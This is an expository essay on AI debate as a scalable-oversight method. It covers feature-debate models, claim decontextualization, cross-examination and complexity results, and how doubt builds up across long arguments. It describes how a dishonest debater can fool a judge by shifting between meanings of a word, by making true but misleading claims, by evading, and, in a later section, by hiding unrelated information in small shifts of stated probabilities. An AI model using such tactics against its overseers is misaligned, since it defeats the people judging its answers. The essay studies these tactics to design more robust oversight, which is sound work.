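True facts alone can mislead a judge. Kovařík and Carey (2019) studied this in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* with a simple model called a feature debate. The world is a list of features, and the question asks for the value of some function f of those features. The debaters know the whole list. Each gives an answer, and then they take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N. Lying about a feature doesn't help a debater, because the judge can check any single feature.

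The judge in this model knows how likely every possible world is and updates correctly on each revealed feature, ending with the average value of f across the worlds that are still possible. The debater whose answer is closer to that average does better. The judge's only weaknesses are that it stops after 2N features and ignores the fact that debaters choose what to reveal.

If the question depends on N features or fewer, the true answer wins, because an honest debater can reveal all of them without help. One more relevant feature can make the judge as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey construct three kinds of question that cause problems, and each has an everyday equivalent.

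Suppose a hall light has ten switches and is on when an odd number of them are up. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, a judge who has seen nine of them still has no idea whether the light is on, because the answer depends on the tenth. If the switches are usually down and the debaters keep revealing ones that are up, the judge assumes each time that the remaining switches are down, and so becomes confident that the light is on, then off, then on again.

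Or suppose a suitcase is ready only if it contains all ten items on a list. It does, and the honest debater says so. If each item had an even chance of being there, the judge gives only a 1 in 32 chance that the suitcase is ready after seeing five items, and a 1 in 2 chance after seeing nine. The dishonest debater can keep the judge unconvinced without finding anything wrong, by talking about something irrelevant, such as the suitcase's colour, until time runs out.

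Some facts look damning until another fact explains them. Suppose a seller says a used car is sound, and the dishonest debater reveals that it was in an accident. The honest debater must now use a turn to reveal that the damage was to a bumper, which a garage has replaced. If the explanation takes several turns, or if the dishonest debater has several such facts, the judge may stop listening before hearing all the explanations.

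None of this happens when the features are independent evidence. Suppose the question is whether some hidden fact X is true, and that once X is settled, knowing one feature tells you nothing about the others. Kovařík and Carey's examples are the answers of survey respondents who are independent of each other and, more roughly, the pros and cons of buying a car. Each feature then has a fixed weight,

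ev = log [P(feature | X is true) / P(feature | X is false)],

and the judge adds up the weights. A feature that is four times as likely if X is true multiplies the odds by four, whether it comes first or last. The judge can still go wrong if one side has much more evidence left when time runs out. But nobody can change the meaning of a piece of evidence by adding another.

Kovařík and Carey also suggest testing a debate by reversing the order of the debaters. If this changes the outcome a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. In their model, when the judge's belief depends on who goes first, the possible error is at least half the range over which that belief varies.

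The debaters in this model can reveal only raw facts. Kovařík and Carey consider higher-level claims critical to debate's success, and the hall light example suggests why. In recursive debate, the dishonest debater might say that seven switches are up, three among the first five and four among the last five. If the total is wrong, the debaters can keep halving the disputed count, as in the example about primes, and after about four rounds the judge looks at one switch. That switch alone is no evidence about the light, but it decides the dispute because the dishonest debater has committed to a position for it. A fact that means nothing without its context can therefore still be useful to check locally, provided that the subclaims connect it to the main question.

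### Does everything bear on everything?

Some philosophers think that context always matters. W. V. Quine argued in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) that we test our beliefs against experience as a body, not one at a time. When a prediction fails, something we believed must be false, but we can't tell what from the failure alone. We can keep any particular belief if we are willing to change enough of the others. When Mercury's orbit didn't match the predictions of Newton's theory, Le Verrier could blame an unseen planet or the theory itself, and he couldn't tell which was at fault from the orbit alone.

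In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor described two features of this kind of reasoning. Evidence for a claim can come from any field, so a discovery in botany might matter to astronomy. How well the evidence supports a claim also depends partly on properties of the entire belief system, such as its simplicity. If this view, known as confirmation holism, is right, P(V | s, C) = P(V | s) will hardly ever hold exactly for a step about the world.

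A reader who commented on the post by Barnes and Christiano made a related point about political and religious disputes. The reader argued that wrong beliefs come in sets, and that whenever one leads to a contradiction, others in the set explain it away. They concluded that two people with opposed worldviews will never agree on which steps are valid.

However, holism is a claim about how strongly the evidence supports a belief. A judge in recursive debate may have a smaller task, which is to say which of two answers is better given premises that both debaters accept. Call the answers A and B, the accepted premises E, and everything else K. The verdict depends on whether the ratio

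P(A | E, K) / P(B | E, K)

is above or below 1. To invent some numbers, learning K might lower the probability of A from 60% to 20% and that of B from 30% to 10%. Both answers are now much less likely, as holism would lead us to expect, but A is still twice as likely as B. If the step is deductive, K makes no difference unless someone is prepared to give up a rule of logic or arithmetic. Quine thought that even this was possible in principle, but it is hardly a promising way to win an argument about train fares.

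The ratio can still cross 1. For Mercury, the better answer depended on whether Newton's theory held so close to the Sun. But in a debate, the opponent's job is to find such facts. The opponent needs to state only the one that changes the verdict, and holism doesn't imply that many facts would change it. Holism is a serious problem for a judge who must decide alone what to read, but when two well-informed debaters address the judge, it mostly means that the relevant fact could come from anywhere.

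A debater still can't easily put the simplicity of an entire theory into one step. "My account needs fewer assumptions overall" is short enough, but the judge would have to read both accounts to check it. Two debaters can also agree on a false premise, especially if they are copies of the same model. The judge may then correctly identify which answer fits the premises better and still choose the wrong one. Holism therefore limits what a judge's comparison can show, but doesn't make it useless.

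### Rewriting a step so that it stands alone

People who use language models to check facts have run into the same problem. They split a long text into short claims and verify each one separately, but a sentence may not make sense outside its paragraph. Rewriting a sentence so that it makes sense on its own is called *decontextualization*.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a sentence about the population of France. RefChecker, an existing system, breaks text into bare facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object. It produces "France has population of 64.5 million" and puts the year and the exclusion of overseas departments into separate facts. Another system, VeriScore, keeps these details in a single sentence, but if the year is wrong, the verifier has to mark the whole sentence as false, including the correct population. TriQua keeps the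 bare fact and attaches the details as labelled qualifiers, so the verifier can reject the year and accept the rest.

Liu and colleagues had two language models check the results. They asked whether each extracted claim was faithful to the source, without adding anything, and whether a reader could understand it alone. These are one model's ratings for 200 long answers on varied subjects:

| System | Form of the claims | Faithful to the source | Understandable alone |
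|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | bare facts | 92.9% | 91.3% |
| VeriScore | full sentences | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| TriQua | bare facts with qualifiers | 98.5% | 95.4% |

Splitting the text into bare facts did worst on both counts. VeriScore's sentences were the easiest to understand alone, but they were less faithful than TriQua's claims. Liu and colleagues read through the results and found that VeriScore sometimes added information that wasn't in the source. In a debate, that would be a serious fault, because the judge would be ruling on something nobody had said. The differences between VeriScore and TriQua are small, though, and Liu and colleagues warn that such automatic ratings are noisy.

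They also tested whether splitting helps at all. They gave a model short claims and the evidence needed to check them, and scored its verdicts with F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Checking each claim whole scored 86.2, compared with 85.9 for TriQua, 83.6 for VeriScore and 81.1 for RefChecker. With a smaller model, the lead over TriQua grew to about four points. One reason was that TriQua rejected a whole claim if it rejected any one subclaim, so it rejected too many true claims.

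This test favours checking claims whole, because the claims were short and the evidence was already available. Recursive debate is for arguments too long to check that way. But the result suggests that debaters should stop splitting an argument once the judge can take in what is left.

The extra length is often modest. In the example about France, the bare fact has six words and VeriScore's self-contained sentence has 13. TriQua's output gives an idea of how often claims need added context. In 157 short biographies, 44% of the facts had at least one qualifier, and in the 200 longer answers, 39% did. Facts with qualifiers had an average of 1.3 each.

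Debaters could also state the context as a separate subclaim instead of adding it to the claim. The step would still get longer, but the opponent could dispute the background directly. *From Articles to Premises* (2026) describes something similar in a collection of evidence from fact-checking articles. Some of the evidence is copied word for word, which is precise but may include pronouns that make no sense outside the article. A second version rewrites these sentences with as few additions as possible and gives each piece of evidence a type. One type, "context", is for background that a reader needs to interpret other premises.

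Rewriting a statement to stand alone sometimes fails. The system in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) can return "Cannot be decontextualized" instead of a list of claims. A debate would need a rule for such cases. In Harth's model, an unsure judge rules against the debater who made the statement. This gives debaters a reason to write clearly, but an honest debater can lose with a correct claim that nobody can make self-contained.

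Pronouns are the easiest thing to fix. *FaithLens* (2025) instructs a model to decide whether a claim can stand alone and, if it can't, to change as little as possible. In one of its examples, "It can also provide an easy way" for children to remember a lesson becomes "Poetry can provide an easy way", which is one word shorter. In another, "In this state" becomes "In the state of nature", which is two words longer.

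But replacing a pronoun doesn't add a fact from elsewhere in the text that cancels an inference. *JointCQ* (2025) uses three tests for claims taken from a longer answer. The source must support them, together they must cover everything checkable in it, and each must be understandable without more context. Suppose the source says that number 612 is a bird and can therefore fly, and mentions elsewhere that it lives in Antarctica. The claim "Number 612 can fly because it is a bird" passes, and a separate claim about Antarctica satisfies the coverage test. A judge who gets only the first claim will understand it and still give the wrong verdict. TriQua's scores for whether claims are understandable alone have the same limitation, because they check for things like unexplained pronouns and relative dates.

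Telling the rewriter to add more wouldn't solve this. A bird can fly unless it is a penguin, an ostrich or a newly hatched chick, or has a broken wing, and the list could go on indefinitely. A debate can instead let the opponent add the one exception that applies, as the honest debater did with the rule about trains before 9.30. This works only if the opponent knows the exception and has room to state it. Three claims as long as VeriScore's sentence about France would exceed the 250-character limit in the 2019 rules.

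Fact-checkers also have the advantage of choosing the new wording themselves. In a debate, the claim may come from a dishonest debater who prefers to keep it vague, because a word with two meanings can be useful later.

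## What happens when a subclaim can be read in two ways?

Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem in the debates they held at OpenAI in 2019. They used people as debaters to find out which rules reward honesty before anyone trained an AI system on them. A physicist who is paid according to how good their answers look to a layperson has a reason to give answers that merely look good. Rules that kept such a physicist honest might also work on an AI system that knows more than the people training it.

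### Physics puzzles for a lay judge

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little calculation. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same. The team wanted puzzles that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right, with no single decisive argument for the answer. A question about slinkies worked poorly because videos show what a slinky does, but none of the debaters could explain why.

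Some puzzles were themselves ambiguous. While preparing the dishonest side, the team sometimes found a reasonable case for a different answer. Barnes and Christiano later added a "question-definer", who knows no more physics than the judge and tells the debaters what the puzzle means without seeing the debate.

At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. The team planned to show the transcripts to online workers and compare their accuracy with that of people who had read nothing, or only one explanation. But the workers rushed, so the team switched to careful judges who could talk to the debaters. The team still saw little prospect of reaching its 90% target. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the iceberg's density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater asked what "density varying" meant and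 added a new question.

Recursion was meant to stop this by limiting each round to one claim. It narrowed the debate, but it also made vague wording more useful to the dishonest debater. The 250-character limit rarely leaves room to define an unfamiliar concept. And when the debaters focus on a single claim, they set aside the other claims that show how the debater who made it was using the words.

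### One claim, two meanings

Suppose someone tells a choir that Saturday's coach will cost nothing because the coach is free that day. If the treasurer doubts that the coach is free, the speaker can produce the company's diary, which has no bookings for Saturday. If the treasurer doubts that a free coach costs nothing, the speaker can reply that this is what "free" means. Each step holds up when checked alone, but the choir will still have to pay, because "free" means "available" in the first step and "without charge" in the second.

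Barnes and colleagues describe the general pattern. The dishonest debater wants to establish Y and argues:

1. X is true.
2. X implies Y.

Suppose a dishonest debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y, but X has two reasonable readings. X₁ is true but doesn't imply Y, and X₂ implies Y but is false. If the honest debater challenges the truth of X, the dishonest debater says that X meant X₁. If the challenge is to the implication, the dishonest debater says that X meant X₂. This is close to the "motte and bailey" fallacy, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and, when someone objects, pretends to have made a modest one.

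The trick depends on who moves first. Let r be the reading that the dishonest debater gives to X, and let c be the step that the honest debater challenges. A sound argument has one reading that survives every challenge:

∃r ∀c (r survives c).

The dishonest debater only needs a reading for each challenge:

∀c ∃r (r survives c).

This is much easier, because the dishonest debater picks the reading after hearing the challenge.

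There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but the dishonest debater in the team's sample debate says there are five, three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If asked to list them, this debater can give 2, 3 and 5 for the first range and 5 and 7 for the second. The debater can count 5 twice because it is unclear whether "between" includes the end points.

| "Between" includes | Three primes between 0 and 5 | Two primes between 5 and 10 | Therefore five primes up to 10 |
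|---|---|---|---|
| both end points | true | true | doesn't follow, because 5 counts twice |
| only the upper one | true | false | follows |
| only the lower one | false | true | follows |
| neither | false | false | doesn't follow, because 5 is left out |

The argument fails under every reading, but not always at the same step. An honest debater who must choose a step to challenge before knowing which reading applies may choose one that the dishonest debater can still defend.

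### The iceberg and its air bubble

In a harder case from the physics debates, an iceberg with a large air bubble in it floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over.

Displacement is the volume of water that an object pushes aside, and a floating object pushes aside its own weight in water. Suppose the ice weighs 900 kg and the bubble, which is entirely below the waterline, holds 200 litres of air. The air weighs almost nothing and a litre of water weighs a kilogram, so the iceberg pushes aside 900 litres, 700 with ice and 200 with air. When the air escapes, water takes its place, and the iceberg sinks until the ice alone pushes aside 900 litres. The ice's displacement has risen from 700 to 900 litres, but the total is still 900 litres, so the water level hasn't changed.

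If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement increases, but no water has to spill. If it means the ice and the bubble together, an increase would make the water rise, but their displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater can use either meaning, depending on which half of the argument is being challenged.

Other terms besides "the iceberg" are ambiguous. Barnes and colleagues point out that "the displacement due to the iceberg" could mean the volume the ice takes up below the waterline, or the larger volume of water the ice's weight pushes aside. It could also include displaced air. "Weight" has two meanings too, because the surrounding air holds the iceberg up very slightly. Any of these differences could decide whether a sentence in the debate is correct.

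The honest debater can try to explain the switch to the judge. Barnes and colleagues' example of such an explanation takes up over 200 of the 250 characters, and the judge has to go back to an earlier round to see how the dishonest debater used the claim. These explanations didn't work reliably in practice, and the team expected much more trouble with concepts less familiar than volume. The judge also couldn't rule against anyone who was ambiguous, because honest debaters are ambiguous too.

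### Which answer is better?

One remedy is to ask the judge to compare a claim with and without an objection, as the 2019 rules do. Suppose the claim is "The iceberg's displacement increases" and the objection is "Only the ice's does, and the total stays the same." The judge can prefer the version with the objection without deciding whether the original claim was true.

Barnes and Christiano framed the whole debate as a choice of the better answer to a question. In their example, "The King of France is bald", "France has no king" is clearly a better answer to a question about the king's hair, so the judge doesn't have to decide whether the original sentence is true or false.

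Comparing two answers helps only when one is better on every reasonable reading. If one debater says there are three primes between 0 and 5 and the other says there are two, the judge still has to know whether 5 counts.

### When the meaning doesn't fit into the debate

If a subclaim has only two readings, the honest debater can ask which one the opponent means before choosing what to challenge. This fails when defining a concept precisely would take more text than the judge can read, because any answer short enough to read leaves several readings open.

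Barnes and colleagues show this with a very long computation. The halving protocol relies on a debater giving the machine's complete state at each halfway point. If the state is larger than the whole debate transcript, the dishonest debater can only describe it. If a state has a million bits and a description has 250 characters, or about 2,000 bits, an average description fits at least 2^998,000 states.

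The honest debater can still handle the first round. The dishonest debater says that the machine starts in state A, is in state B at the halfway point and ends in the wrong state, C. Starting from A, the machine actually reaches one halfway state, but it would have to pass through a different one to end in C. These two states differ in at least one bit. The honest debater asks for that bit of B, and the answer shows which half of the claim is false.

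After two rounds, the debaters disagree about a stretch of the computation whose beginning and end have only been described. Exponentially many versions of the midpoint may fit some version of the beginning, and exponentially many may fit some version of the end, even if none fits both. Asking about one bit rules out some of these versions, but leaves far too many for the honest debater to work through.

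A commenter on the post compared this kind of evasion to a guessing game in which one player thinks of a word and the other asks questions to find it. Whenever the guesses come close, the first player can switch to another word that fits all the earlier answers. The answers therefore stay consistent even though the player never commits to one word.

### Questioning a copy

Barnes told Filan that she first considered making debaters write down every claim they might need before the debate began, but the tree of possible claims was too large to write down. Christiano mentioned the difficulty to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. She suggested asking a version of the debater that doesn't have the knowledge gained later.

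This became cross-examination. Under the 2019 rules it works like this:

1. When a debater makes a claim, the system keeps a copy of the debater as it was at that moment.
2. Later in the debate, the opponent can ask the copy about the claim, in at most 200 characters.
3. The copy answers, also in at most 200 characters. It has seen nothing that came after the claim, so it doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent is attacking.
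4. The opponent can repeat the question, perhaps ten times, to copies that can't communicate with each other, and can choose which answer to show the judge.

The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only what a debater quotes. Barnes explained to Filan that the questioning also gives each statement a definite meaning, which is whatever its author would have said it meant right after writing it.

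In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the copies whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers both the ice and the air or only the ice. If they mostly say "only the ice", the debater quotes one of them and attacks the inference, since an increase in the ice's displacement doesn't make the water spill. If they mostly say "the ice and the air", the debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air escapes rather than sinking.

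The dishonest debater could also answer at random. If each copy is equally likely to give either answer, the chance that ten copies all agree is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%, so the honest debater can almost always find two that contradict each other. If the copies agree but the debater later gives a different meaning, the honest debater can quote a copy's answer to show the contradiction.

With cross-examination, the dishonest debater has to choose a reading r before learning the challenge c, and no single reading can be defended against every challenge. In the prime debate, the honest debater asks the copy to define "between 5 and 10" in mathematical symbols. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so the honest debater challenges the claim that there are two. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have challenged the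 addition instead.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination expands the class of problems debate can solve in theory from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, even if the solution is exponentially long. It contains PSPACE, and most complexity theorists believe it is strictly larger.

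A colouring puzzle shows why it matters that the copies can't communicate. Suppose a short program defines a map with 2^100 regions by specifying which pairs share a border. Alice says that three colours are enough to give every two neighbours different colours, and Bob disagrees. Alice can't write out her colouring, which has more than 10^30 entries. But Bob can name two neighbouring regions in 200 bits, then ask one copy of Alice for the colour of the first and another copy for the colour of the second.

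If a single copy of Alice answered both questions, it could always name two different colours. Separate copies can't coordinate like that unless they all answer from the same complete colouring. If no valid colouring exists, that colouring must give some pair of neighbours the same colour, and Bob asks about that pair. Alice therefore has to stay consistent with one complete colouring, even though it is enormous and nobody ever writes it down.

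The long computation works in a similar way. Copies of the dishonest debater from the start of the debate can say what any bit of any state is supposed to be. The honest debater questions them to trace the error to a single step, which involves only a few bits. If the dishonest debater states those bits as the copies would, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If it changes one, the honest debater asks the copies for that bit and shows the contradiction.

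The theory makes two strong assumptions, that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that each knows how the other would answer any question, or at least how likely each answer is. Without that knowledge, Bob wouldn't know which pair of regions to name. Barnes and colleagues argue that each of two copies of the same model knows everything the other knows. That doesn't follow automatically, because a copy that spends its effort defending one answer may never work out the details of the other answer. Barnes told Filan that the debaters would also share activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. The honest debater could then access what the dishonest one plans to say.

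She called the assumption of unlimited computing power unreasonable. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial-time computation, debate can be trusted only within a much smaller class, MA. For problems in MA, a debater can write out an entire proof, and a polynomial-time checker that may use random choices can verify it. The drop from NEXP comes from flaws that nobody can find, which cross-examination doesn't help with.

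Cross-examination is still useful to debaters with realistic limits. For computations that take a polynomial number of steps, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that it reduces what the judge has to read. In the halving protocol, the judge's work grows with S, the amount of memory that the computation uses. With cross-examination, it grows with l, the length of one question to the oracle:

without: O(S log T)

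with: O(l log T),

where T is the number of steps. In a review of thousands of studies, S might include notes on all of them, while l might be the length of a question about one.

### How a dishonest debater might get around it

Barnes and colleagues were hopeful about cross-examination but thought a mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat it. A copy could reply that the question is badly framed and that neither answer is quite right. The honest debater can then rephrase the question and show the judge any further evasions. The team also argued that a debater who won't say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to rely on it later. But sometimes a question really is badly framed, and the judge has to tell this apart from evasion.

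Honest debaters can also contradict themselves. In the comments on the post, a reader imagined a question so obscure and irrelevant that two honest people would answer it differently. A dishonest debater could look for such a question, because the 2019 rules let a debater ask the same question ten times and show the judge the most convenient answer. An honest debater who had never considered whether "the iceberg" includes the air might answer both ways.

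Barnes and colleagues also thought that the debate game has no equilibrium, meaning no set of strategies that every player would want to keep to. The dishonest debater's copies need to agree with each other but surprise the honest debater, which is another copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other and a team loses if its members play different moves. Teammates can't plan in secret, because their opponents would know any rule they used, and if they play at random, they fail to match two times in three. AI debaters might therefore keep changing their strategies throughout training without settling on honesty.

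The dishonest debater might also settle for a draw. Barnes and colleagues worried that cross-examination could offer new ways to delay or confuse a debate until nobody wins. A training method that produces mostly draws is useless even if dishonest debaters never win.

Cross-examination also doesn't limit which claims a debater chooses to make. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in which a debater states a probability at every step. If the opponent objects, the judge checks the probability only to within a small margin. The debater can therefore shift each number slightly without much risk of losing, and use the shifts to tell the judge something unrelated to the question. Each shift conveys very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues suggest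 having the cross-examiner also look for small deviations that persist over several rounds.

### Copies of people and copies of models

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so the 2019 team had to find substitutes. In one, a debater asks the opponent about an earlier claim and, if the answer is unexpected, can take the debate back to the round where that claim appeared. The opponent commits to the answer, and they replay the debate from there. This depends on good faith, because a debater who is about to lose could keep going back.

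The other substitute uses teams of two. When a debater answers a question about an earlier claim, the opponent can challenge the answer. The debater's teammate, who has seen the debate only up to that claim, then answers the same question. The opponent's teammate sees both answers and tries to guess which one the debater's teammate gave. If the guess is correct, the opponent's team wins the debate. The researchers hadn't tested this when they described it, and a reader found a weakness. A debater with a less than 50% chance of winning should always issue a challenge, because even a blind guess is right half the time.

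The evidence that cross-examination works is thin. Barnes and colleagues said it seemed to help in practice and gave worked examples, but they didn't report how often judges were right with and without it. In her interview with Filan, Barnes listed ambiguity among the problems the team thought they had fixed by changing the rules.

Language models should be much easier to test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a model with the earlier messages removed from its context can serve as an independent copy. But the copy must not be able to work out what has happened since. A question such as "You did mean only the ice, didn't you?" might reveal the line of attack, and so might notes the debater has kept in a file.

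Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) make this condition explicit in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. They study a single untrusted AI system, the prover, whose state the verifier can save and restore. Suppose the prover has composed a long message and the verifier wants to read two bits of it. If the verifier asks for both, the prover can adapt the second answer to the first question. Instead, the verifier asks for one bit, restores the prover to its state just after it composed the message, and asks for the other. The prover then can't adapt its second answer to the first question, unless it has outside storage that the verifier doesn't also restore.

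Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on a program that recognises handwritten digits. The largest computation called this program 2^26 (about 67 million) times, while the verifier typically needed only about 76 calls. They also applied rewinding to a standard hash function, which turns data into a short code. Neither experiment involved arguments in ordinary language, so they don't show whether a language model would commit to one meaning of "the iceberg".

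No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tried cross-examination with language-model debaters. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends it, describing it as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking whether a statement is true or false. But the early language-model experiments it reviews mostly used reading-comprehension questions, with debaters quoting from a text the judge couldn't see. Newer work, such as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), compares ordinary debate with simpler formats.

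It is also unclear how cross-examination would fit into the latest designs. Prover-estimator debate does not allow for it, because the estimator makes no counterarguments. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists as an open problem how to bring back counterarguments, and possibly cross-examination, without losing that protocol's protection against obfuscated arguments.

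## How can true or nearly certain steps lead to a false conclusion?

Cross-examination can hold a debater to one meaning, but the debater can still mislead the judge with clear, true claims. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public statements, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence and context warrant. This definition does not depend on whether the individual statements are true.

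### The missing pound

In the 2019 debates at OpenAI, the dishonest debater often divided the problem wrongly and then made true claims about each part. An old riddle works the same way. Three guests pay £30 for a hotel room. The manager realises that the room costs only £25 and gives the porter £5 to return. The porter gives each guest £1 and keeps £2. The guests have now paid £27 and the porter has £2, which makes £29. Where is the other pound?

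Suppose a dishonest debater argues that a pound has disappeared, and offers three subclaims:

- The guests have paid £27 in total.
- The porter has £2.
- 27 and 2 make 29, which is one less than the 30 they handed over.

All three are true, so an honest debater who has to dispute one of them will lose. But no pound is missing. The £27 is made up of the £25 in the till and the £2 in the porter's pocket, so adding the porter's £2 to it counts that £2 twice.

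It also mattered who set up the problem. The OpenAI team thought debates went worse when the honest debater could only attack the other side's account and not present one too. Their rules therefore have both debaters write their arguments at the same time. In the £30 example, the honest debater would say where the money is now: £25 in the till, £3 with the guests and £2 with the porter.

Barnes and Christiano describe a more direct remedy, which they call meta-debate. Every argument comes with an extra question: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" The debaters can dispute this question like any subclaim, so an honest debater who accepts all three statements about the hotel can choose it for the next round and explain the double counting there.

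### Is the question about the overall answer still local?

The extra question is an implication step in the form of a comparison, and answering it still takes little work in the hotel example. The honest debater has to mention the till, which the dishonest debater left out, but then the judge only has to check that 25 plus 2 is 27.

*What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) examined news previews that are factually correct but mislead by leaving something out. Adding the missing background or conditions was often enough to prevent the wrong inference.

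When the subclaims don't settle which answer is better, a judge needs information beyond them. Suppose a debater says that a bridge is unsafe because it is ninety years old and has never had a major repair. Both facts may be true, but they don't establish whether the bridge is safe. To decide which answer is better given these facts, the judge must rely on whatever else they know about bridges. The honest debater can bring in last year's inspection, but then the debaters are arguing about the bridge's safety again. Deciding which answer is better given the subclaims can therefore be as hard as the main question, and the rule doesn't guarantee that the next round will be easier.

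The debate could also go on indefinitely. In Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), the Tortoise accepts an argument's premises but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds a premise saying that it follows. The Tortoise then asks for another premise saying that the conclusion follows from all of these, and so on without end. A debater could keep disputing the extra question in the same way. Barnes and Christiano discourage this by making debaters give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate goes next. The judge must still eventually see for themselves which answer the premises favour.

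### Small doubts that add up

An argument can also fail because each of its steps is slightly doubtful. Let Eᵢ be the event that step i is wrong. For two steps,

P(E₁ or E₂) = P(E₁) + P(E₂) − P(E₁ and E₂) ≤ P(E₁) + P(E₂).

Adding further steps one at a time gives

P(at least one error) ≤ P(E₁) + P(E₂) + … + P(Eₙ).

A valid argument can have a false conclusion only if at least one premise is false, so the probability that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. Adams and Levine state this as a theorem about "uncertainty", their term for the probability that a proposition is false. They point out that a paradox like the lottery paradox, in which near-certain premises lead to a conclusion with little or no chance of being true, needs many premises.

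For short arguments, the theorem is reassuring. Three premises that are each 99% likely give a conclusion that is at least 97% likely. With a hundred such premises, the limit on the chance of error is 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing. If the errors are independent, the chance that all hundred premises are true is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

For a 90% chance that all hundred are true, each has to be about 99.9% likely, because 0.9^(1/100) ≈ 0.999. Every tenfold increase in length requires roughly a tenfold cut in the error rate:

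| Chance that each step is right | All of 10 right | All of 100 right | All of 1,000 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If the errors aren't independent, a hundred steps that are each 99% likely to be true can have anywhere from a 0% to a 99% chance of all being true. Suppose a hundred temperature readings come from one thermometer, which has a 1% chance of being faulty, and the readings are wrong only if it is. Then there is a 99% chance that they are all correct. But in a lottery with a hundred tickets, each ticket is 99% likely to lose and one must win, so the claims that each ticket will lose can't all be true.

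A claim tree makes the build-up of doubt harder to notice than a list does. Suppose a main claim has four levels of subclaims below it, and each claim above the bottom level has three subclaims, which makes 81 leaves. Each leaf has an independent 99% chance of being true, and each claim above the leaves is true only if its three subclaims are. The claims just above the leaves are then 97% likely, and a judge might reasonably accept them. But if everyone treats these claims as certain, the 3% chance that each is false is ignored at the next level. If the debaters keep track of it, they get 91% and 76% for claims at the next two levels and 44% for the main claim, even though no single step combines more than three claims.

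Debaters therefore need to state probabilities, but this changes what it means to win. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that is 98% likely, which the dishonest debater puts at 99.99%. The claim turns out to be true 98% of the time, and each time the dishonest debater's number looks better. A debater trained only to win would learn to exaggerate. They propose a scoring rule under which debaters do best on average by stating their real probabilities. With a logarithmic score, the exaggeration gains ln(0.9999/0.98) ≈ 0.02 when the claim is true and loses ln(0.02/0.0001) ≈ 5.3 when it is false. On average, the dishonest debater's advantage is

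0.98 × 0.02 − 0.02 × 5.3 ≈ −0.09,

so exaggerating doesn't pay.

This still requires a judge who can make very fine distinctions. Barnes and Christiano show two partly expanded claim trees for honest arguments about physics puzzles, each with around 30 claims, in which the largest disagreement at a leaf is between about 100% and 96%. If thirty independent claims were each 96% likely, the chance that they were all true would be 29%, so a debater can reject a conclusion while hardly disagreeing with any of the claims behind it. They found that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a leaf to favour the honest debater, and thought this was probably unreasonable.

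### The preface and the heap

The preface paradox, which David Makinson introduced in 1965, illustrates this build-up of doubt. An author has checked every statement in her book and believes each one. But she knows that even careful authors make mistakes, so she writes in the preface that some errors must remain. She therefore also believes that the statements aren't all true.

Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, describes a common answer. A book's author is slightly less than certain of each statement in it, and with enough statements these doubts add up to a strong belief that there is an error somewhere. A judge who ruled on the book one statement at a time could reasonably accept every statement and still be sure that the book contained a mistake. Joining the statements with "and" loses certainty, and Makinson's later article, *Logical questions behind the lottery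 and preface paradoxes*, accordingly treats this kind of joining as a "lossy" rule.

The sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap, is harder to explain away. One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap. If one grain doesn't, two don't, and if two don't, three don't. Enough of these steps lead to the conclusion that a million grains don't make a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, updated 2025) quotes an everyday version from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington. It never matters whether you do an unwelcome task today or tomorrow, but it clearly matters if you never do it.

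The book's author could find her mistake by doing more research, but more facts about the grains wouldn't show where the heap argument goes wrong. Philosophers called epistemicists say that a heap begins at an exact number of grains, so one of the steps is false, but we can't know which. Supervaluationists say that "heap" can be made precise in many acceptable ways. Each of them makes some step false, but not always the same one, so no particular step is definitely false. On either view, the honest debater knows that the argument fails but can't identify the step where it does.

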